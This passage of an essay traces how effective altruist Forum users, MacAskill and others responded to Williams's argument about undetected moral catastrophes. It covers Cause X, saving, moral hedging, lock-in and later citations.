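Readers who accepted Williams's argument still had to decide what to do about a wrong that nobody could identify. They disagreed about whether to save money for it, whether to hedge against it, and how fast a society should be able to change.

### Cause X

Two days after Linch posted his outline, the user EdoArad commented that effective altruists already claim, in part, that several moral catastrophes are happening now, because people do too little about global poverty, animal suffering and threats to humanity's survival. On this view, the catastrophes nobody has noticed are Cause X, the movement's name for a hugely important problem it has not yet recognized.

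Effective altruists were already looking for such a problem. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is an interview with the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, for the careers organization 80,000 Hours. MacAskill said he could easily get himself into a state where he thought it overwhelmingly likely that the movement had chosen the wrong problems, because our moral and factual knowledge is so poor. He described Cause X as a problem that would matter far more than the movement's current top causes. People might already have dismissed it, or might lack the concepts for it.

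EdoArad's reading is close, but Cause X need not be a catastrophe in Williams's sense, which has to be wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. An undetected asteroid on course for Earth could be Cause X without anyone having done wrong. The difference in size matters more in practice. Williams sets his bar at about a million victims a year, while Cause X has to outrank the problems effective altruists already work on. He counts over a billion people as desperately poor or horribly oppressed, so a newly discovered wrong with a million victims could meet his bar and still rank well below poverty. Nobody would be working on it yet, which counts in its favor, and it might deserve priority if it were also cheap to fix, but Williams's argument gives no reason to expect that.

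### Saving for a moral emergency

EdoArad also suggested that effective altruists could make preparing for catastrophes they haven't discovered a major goal. He thought the idea of reserving resources was "a very interesting argument to invest in economic growth".

Williams thinks that poverty makes a society inflexible, but he recommends saving, and a society can grow quickly while saving very little for emergencies. Growth could also add victims every year if the hidden wrong lies in something people buy more of as they get richer. Wealth doesn't guarantee flexibility either, since the American towns that Williams criticizes for being navigable only by car are not poor.

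Linch questioned whether the world as a whole can save. He is right about financial savings, because every loan is one party's asset and another's debt, so the two cancel out worldwide. But the world can still save in real things, by storing food, building machines, training people and learning more. These help in a moral emergency only if people can turn them to a new use. A slaughterhouse, for example, is a form of saving that would be worth little to a society that had just given up meat. So Williams's advice to make cities and appliances easy to modify may matter more than how much anyone saves.

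The problem is also smaller for Williams than for Linch, because Williams uses "we" to mean liberal Westerners, and Americans in particular, and a single country can save by lending to others. An effective altruist who counts everyone's interests equally will more naturally ask about the whole world, which can't save that way.

JoeThePorcupine replied to Linch that governments could save by keeping their debt low. He added that someone who cared enough about moral emergencies might even want "negative" debt, with money invested in the private sector. But he guessed that preparing for such emergencies justified only about five percentage points less debt. He thought it would be enough for governments to raise taxes and cut domestic spending once an extremely urgent cause appeared.

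Taxing later costs nothing if no emergency comes, but voters would have to agree to pay just when they learned that they were the wrongdoers. A fund set aside beforehand might weaken complaints about cost like the one Williams recalls from antebellum Southerners. JoeThePorcupine's better point was about known problems, whose victims can't be helped in the meantime with money held back for an unknown catastrophe. He wanted rich governments to spend much more on foreign aid now, and thought some of what the United States spends on health care could save many more lives in a poorer country.

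Effective altruists had their own debate about saving, which they called patient philanthropy, meaning investing money now to give more later. In August 2020 it took up much of the thread under Max_Daniel's question about major insights since 2015, and he later named it as one of three broad developments of the period. Participants traced the idea to the economist Robin Hanson, Frank Ramsey's 1928 work and the Stern review of climate change, but none mentioned Williams. Much of their discussion was about whether interest rates reward anyone willing to wait, because most people are impatient. Williams's reason for saving, that we may later know about a wrong we can't see now, would hold even if interest rates were low.

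### Hedging against moral mistakes

Moral hedging means acting so as to limit the harm if a moral view one doubts turns out to be true. For example, someone who doubts that animals matter might go vegan just in case. Williams grants that this can make sense, and cites Peter Singer's advice not to shoot at something moving in the bushes if it might be another hunter. But he thinks a society can't rely on hedging against each risk separately, for three reasons:

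- Errors lie in opposite directions. We may be fighting too many foreign wars and shedding blood without justification, or too few and abandoning oppressed peoples to tyrants. Neither choice is safe.
- Hedges compete for resources. Money spent on conserving the environment can't also feed the starving.
- No one can hedge against an issue that nobody has noticed.

Williams then proposes faster intellectual progress and a more flexible society as ways to "hedge against a generic moral catastrophe rather than specific ones". Linch's outline lists hedging under "Discarded possibility". It includes the point about opposite errors but omits the competition for resources and the generic hedge, so someone who read only the outline could think that Williams opposes all hedging.

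In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill defends a method that works even when no option is safe. He compares it to deciding whether to drink a beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to be poisoned. It is sensible to leave the beer, because death is much more than a hundred times as bad as the beer is good. He would likewise give each moral view a probability, consider how good or bad an act would be if that view were true, and choose the act with the best expected result.

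Suppose someone thinks a practice is 10% likely to be gravely wrong and 90% likely to be harmless. If it is wrong, continuing it means a loss of 100 units. If it is harmless, giving it up means a loss of 5. Continuing then has an expected loss of 10 units, and stopping has an expected loss of 4.5. Either choice could be a mistake, but stopping is clearly better. Someone with a limited budget can use the same sort of calculation to choose between hedges. So Williams's first two reasons show that hedging is difficult and often can't remove the risk, but not that it is useless.

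But the example assumed that wrongness can be measured in the same units under both moral views, which is a considerable difficulty. MacAskill discusses a choice between killing one person and letting five die. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, thinks it very wrong to let the five die, and a non-consequentialist thinks it extremely wrong to kill the one. It isn't obvious whose view has more at stake. Absolute prohibitions are even harder to include. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that lying is infinitely wrong, then by this calculation it is wrong to tell a lie that would save a hundred lives, a conclusion MacAskill calls crazy.

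The calculation also can't include a wrong that nobody has thought of. To address this, MacAskill recommends research in moral philosophy and keeping humanity's options open, which is similar to Williams's generic hedge.

One of the main lessons Bentham's Bulldog draws from Williams's paper is precaution. His best guess is that abortion isn't murder, but he would strongly support a low-cost way to greatly reduce the number of abortions, because even a 5% chance that society is killing millions of babies alarms him. Williams warns that society could err in either direction on this issue, so whether a measure is "low cost" depends partly on whether it risks the opposite error. Better contraception would reduce abortions without pressing anyone to continue a pregnancy, though some religious views object to contraception too. A ban would protect fetuses only by risking the opposite error. Hedging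 works best when the opposite error is small, or when people can find an option that avoids both errors.

### Whether the argument was new

Linch gave his own view of hedging on 9 December 2021, when he answered Max_Daniel's question from sixteen months earlier. He credited Williams's paper with four points: its two arguments, the warning that people who consider themselves morally enlightened are not exempt, and the limits of hedging. For example, refusing to eat insects in case they matter does not robustly protect against unknown catastrophes.

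He estimated that the paper had made him "maybe 15% less optimistic" about hedging as a robust strategy. He was guessing years after he first read the paper, and he didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. The change is modest, given that his outline had called hedging a discarded possibility.

Linch added that the points seemed so obvious in retrospect that he would be surprised if nobody had made them before 2015. He asked philosophers and philosophy students for earlier sources, but nobody seems to have replied.

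Some of the answer was in Williams's footnotes, which the outline omits. He says that his basic point about blind spots appears in Singer's 1974 article "All Animals Are Equal". Singer warned there against talking of "the last remaining form of discrimination", because the liberation movements had shown how hard it is to notice latent prejudice. Singer had therefore already made the claim that we might have moral blind spots, but Williams goes further and argues that we probably do. Williams also quotes Aristotle's remark that one can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, and he cites a 2000 book by Lockhart when discussing hedging under moral uncertainty and its problems. None of these notes cites an earlier author who had combined these ideas into an argument about how society should spend its money.

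That combination was probably not new enough to meet the thread's standard. Max_Daniel had asked for insights that were major and new, and had excluded the spread of older ideas. His examples of "major" included longtermism itself. Linch suspected that all four points were older, which was a reason to leave the paper off the list.

Others in the thread were Tobias Baumann, who thought there had been no new major insights since 2015, and Stefan Schubert, who saw few and preferred to think that good early research had quickly found most of the big ones. Max_Daniel agreed that there probably hadn't been any single insight that met the standard. All three wrote in 2020, before Linch's answer, so they weren't judging Williams's paper.

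Baumann thought most of the progress had come from smaller insights and from refining and spreading old ones, because an idea mentioned in an obscure place has much less effect than one the whole community knows. If he is right, the outline could have been useful even if none of its points were new.

### Fast change or lasting progress

Linch's main disagreement with Williams was about the speed of progress. In his review of the outline, he wrote that he was at least as worried about "anti-progress", in which a society does "horrifyingly dumb and new things in the name of good", as about progress being too slow. He was especially worried about lock-in, in which a society's values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. He remembered having this disagreement when he wrote the outline, but his notes didn't include it.

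The longer a lock-in could last, the sooner a more flexible society would have to end an existing catastrophe to make up for a small added risk of one. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose that flexibility would end a catastrophe with a million victims a year ten years sooner, sparing ten million people. Suppose also that it adds one percentage point to the chance of a new catastrophe that has as many victims a year and lasts a thousand years. That catastrophe would have a billion victims, so the added risk amounts to ten million expected victims, which cancels the gain.

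Williams also dislikes lock-in, as his attack on the Corwin Amendment shows, and his sunset clauses would let a bad new law expire as easily as a good one. This answers part of Linch's worry. But a flexible society can vote to give up its flexibility, and letting a law expire can't undo the deaths it caused. Linch also wrote that he had come to take near-term extinction much more seriously, and after extinction nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

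One compromise would be to make policies easy to change and the rules for changing them hard to change. Williams leans this way, since he condemns amendments to the amendment process more strongly than other amendments. He doesn't say how to stop a determined majority from passing such an amendment, and he is suspicious of rigid constitutions, which are the obvious protection.

The order of his two remedies may also matter. Williams says that people who can't recognize what they are doing wrong would make random changes, as likely to be for the worse as for the better. He also fears that American society lacks a marketplace of ideas in which good ideas win. These are reasons to work on recognizing wrongs before making society much easier to change, but he recommends doing both now.

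MacAskill would make the largest decisions much more slowly. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he proposed a "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend perhaps ten thousand years working out what is valuable before settling the stars or committing itself to one kind of civilization. He wants humanity to lock in as little as possible during that time. He thinks ten thousand years is negligible compared with the billions that might follow.

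A delay of ten thousand years would matter to the victims of an ongoing catastrophe. At a million a year, there would be ten billion of them. But MacAskill's proposal postpones only the choices that would commit civilization to one direction, and people could still end wrongs as they found them. The same distinction narrows the disagreement between Williams and Linch, since speed is most valuable for stopping a harm and most dangerous for making a permanent commitment.

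### Later citations

Few EA works on cause prioritization or moral uncertainty seem to name Williams or the outline. Apart from Linch's own comments, three turned up.

The earliest source is Wiblin and Harris's interview with MacAskill from January 2018, a year and a half before the outline appeared on the Forum. The show notes list Williams's paper among the works discussed, but neither speaker names him in the transcript. MacAskill makes a similar inductive argument from the history of moral thought. He says that Kant ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society, and that we are extremely unlikely to have escaped errors of that kind. It isn't clear whether he took any of this from Williams.

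Unlike Williams, MacAskill also uses the history to argue that utilitarianism, which tells people to maximize total well-being, has a better record than its rivals. His evidence is that Bentham and Mill supported women's education and the humane treatment of animals long before most people did. He admits that the sample is small and that their views on colonialism were bad. A further problem is that he judges past philosophers by how well they anticipated our values, which, by his own induction, probably contain terrible mistakes.

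In his essay, Bentham's Bulldog uses Williams's paper to argue for a wider moral circle, more philosophy in schools and careful reflection before irreversible decisions, such as creating huge numbers of digital minds or letting a few powerful people decide how to use the resources of space. He doesn't compare causes in any detail.

The paper comes closest to affecting a ranking of causes in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from the research organization Forethought. MacAskill compares making humanity more likely to survive this century with making the long-run future better if it does. For illustration, he supposes that survival is 80% likely and that a future in which we survive would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making the surviving futures as good as possible would gain 72%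 (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much. But the second kind of work may be much harder to make progress on, so he doesn't conclude that it should come first.

The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, and MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend a low figure partly by pointing to moral catastrophes. In their essay "No Easy Eutopia", they argue that a single flaw can destroy much of a society's value without most people noticing. People with different moral views can each think that the world has lost much of its potential value. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and socialists see extreme inequality and alienated workers.

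MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Williams in a footnote and explain that they use his term differently. They define a moral catastrophe mainly as a large loss of value, whether or not anyone shares responsibility for it. The undetected asteroid could therefore count as a moral catastrophe, so their definition fits Cause X better than Williams's does. But it leaves out the guilt of the perpetrators, which was Williams's starting point. MacAskill also says that the series doesn't require moral realism, because an antirealist can ask what they would prefer after ideal reflection. Williams asked readers to set aside the catastrophes they already believed in, while Moorhouse and MacAskill name several, prominently including the treatment of farmed animals.

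Moorhouse and MacAskill's reasoning about the future resembles Williams's disjunctive argument, though they don't credit him for it. They suggest treating the future's value as the product of many factors, such as how people understand well-being, how they treat digital beings and how they divide up outer space. With five factors, a future that scored 70% on each would have only about 17% of the possible value. Williams multiplies the chances that each practice is acceptable, while Moorhouse and MacAskill multiply how well a society does on each factor. In both cases, a society can get most things right and still fall far short.
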